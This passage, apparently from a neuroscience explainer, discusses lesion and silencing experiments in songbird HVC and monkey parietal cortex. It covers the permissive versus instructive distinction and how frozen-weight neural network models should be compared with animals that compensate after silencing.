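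In the researchers' model, HVC is a chain of groups of neurons, each group exciting the next. Without input from Nif, activity often died out before the end of the chain. The chain worked again after each neuron adjusted its own threshold until its firing rate recovered. This kind of adjustment, called homeostasis, needs no information about whether the song is correct.

Otchy and colleagues call a region permissive if a behaviour needs its activity at the time but gets no essential information from it, and instructive if it supplies such information. Unit B in the earlier two-unit example is permissive, because unit A can't store its bit without B's constant output, but that output carries no information about the bit.

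A network with frozen weights and biases can't make this adjustment. After a permanent lesion, such a network therefore resembles an animal in the first minutes after silencing, however long the network runs, and a deficit may reflect the loss of a merely permissive input. To imitate lasting loss, the experimenter could let each surviving unit adjust its bias, without feedback about the task, until its average activity returns to its old level. In the two-unit example, losing B raises A's average activity from 0 to nearly 1. Bringing the average back to 0 lowers A's bias from 0.9 to 0 and restores both of A's resting states. If A is lost instead, no change in B's bias can restore the memory.

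Brief silencing can also make a region look less important than it is, if the animal adapts during the experiment. Jeurissen and colleagues silenced parietal cortex in one hemisphere of four monkeys and had them choose between a left and a right target. At first the monkeys avoided the target on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere, choosing it on only about 60% of the trials where it was correct, compared with 80% to 100% for the other target. In most sessions this bias had almost disappeared after 500 trials, and in the three monkeys silenced repeatedly with the same drug, it became weaker from one session to the next.

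Recordings showed that the area stayed silent, so the neurons had not recovered. At the end of the experiment, two of the monkeys still preferred a treat on the unaffected side, so the compensation was specific to the task. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that this compensation may explain why some earlier studies found small effects or none, though those studies had also silenced a smaller volume of cortex.

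A network with frozen weights cannot relearn, but its surviving units can still compensate immediately. The fairest comparison is therefore with an animal's first trials after its first silencing, before it has had time to adapt. If an animal's bias shrinks steadily to zero over the first 500 trials of a 1,000-trial session, the session average is only a quarter of the initial bias. A frozen network that reproduced the initial bias exactly would then appear to overstate the animal's deficit fourfold when compared with that average.
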